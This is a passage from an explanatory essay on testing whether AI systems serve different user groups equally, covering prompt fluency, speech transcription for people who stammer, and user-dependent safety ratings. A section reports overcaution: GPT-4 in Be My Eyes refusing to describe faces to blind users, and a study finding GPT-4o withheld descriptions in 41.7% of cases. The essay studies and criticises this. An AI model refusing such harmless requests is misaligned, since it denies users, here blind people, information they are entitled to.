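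Evidence from ordinary writing tasks fits this distinction fairly well. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on English prompts that imitated Chinese speakers with different levels of fluency. Weak organisation, vocabulary or development of ideas in the prompts carried over into the replies, but spelling mistakes mostly did not. Raising one aspect of a prompt's fluency by one level on a four-level scale improved the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

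Some of that difference may be legitimate, because a prompt with poorly developed ideas gives the model less information. In the *MIRA* study, the more literate questions also had clearer contextual details as well as better terminology, so the models may have given fuller replies partly because the questions contained more information. To separate wording from content, an evaluator could list the facts in each message and compare only messages with the same list.

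Many voice assistants first convert a recording into text, and the software may drop or mistranscribe words from someone who stammers or has slurred speech. The model then receives a message with information missing, even if a friend of the speaker would have understood every word. The assistant should repeat the message it received and ask whether that is correct. A test on clean transcripts would miss this problem, so the evaluator needs recordings.

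A message can also be complete and clear but lack the information needed to give safe advice. For example, the safe dose of a painkiller is different for a child and an adult. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a model rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without information about the user, it rated the advice 5 out of 7. When given the profile of a highly vulnerable person, such as someone with heavy debts and little support, it rated the same advice 3.

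The ratings are rough, because the team did not check them systematically against human experts. Adding the details that users said they would probably mention did not close the gap, nor did adding those that professionals considered most important. It is therefore right to treat users' words equally whatever their spelling or dialect, but a system may still need to ask about a person's age, health or money to reply safely.

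### When a safety rule withholds faces

A safety rule can itself make a system work worse for a group of users. In 2023, Be My Eyes was testing GPT-4 with vision as the basis for its description service. The New York Times reported in July that the app had stopped describing faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, with a message that they had been hidden for privacy reasons. OpenAI was worried that the system could identify strangers and make biased remarks about people's appearance.

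That September, OpenAI published a system card for the model, a document describing its risks and safety tests. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the rule denied blind users information they wanted, which sighted people can get by looking, such as what the people they met looked like or what was in their own photographs. OpenAI planned to let the service describe faces without naming anyone.

The refusal to describe faces is needless, and an average score would hide it. A sighted tester loses almost nothing when a model won't describe a face, and may not think to ask for a description. An evaluator who had collected harmless requests from blind people would have found the problem quickly.

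More recent models generally do describe people. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 realistic computer-generated pictures of people, with prompts suggesting that the person shown might have a disability. Eleven of the models gave partial or no descriptions in fewer than 8% of cases, but GPT-4o did so in 41.7%. Some of that caution was reasonable, because the prompts invited guesses about things the pictures didn't show. GPT-4o made such guesses in 2.7% of cases, while Gemma 3 4B, which rarely withheld descriptions, made them in 94.3%. The prompts were about the person in the picture, not a blind user, so the study doesn't establish how well current assistants answer a blind person's questions about a face.

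System cards could report such failures by user group, and OpenAI's have included some breakdowns. The 2025 GPT-5 card gives scores by language, but on a knowledge test, not a safety test. The 2024 GPT-4o card comes closer because it also compares refusals across voices. OpenAI generated spoken questions using 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries. It found only slightly lower accuracy than with its own standard voices, and no difference in which requests the model refused. This is useful evidence about accents, but it doesn't cover stammering or slurred speech. The results are also averaged over the 27 voices, so they could hide a large drop for one of them.
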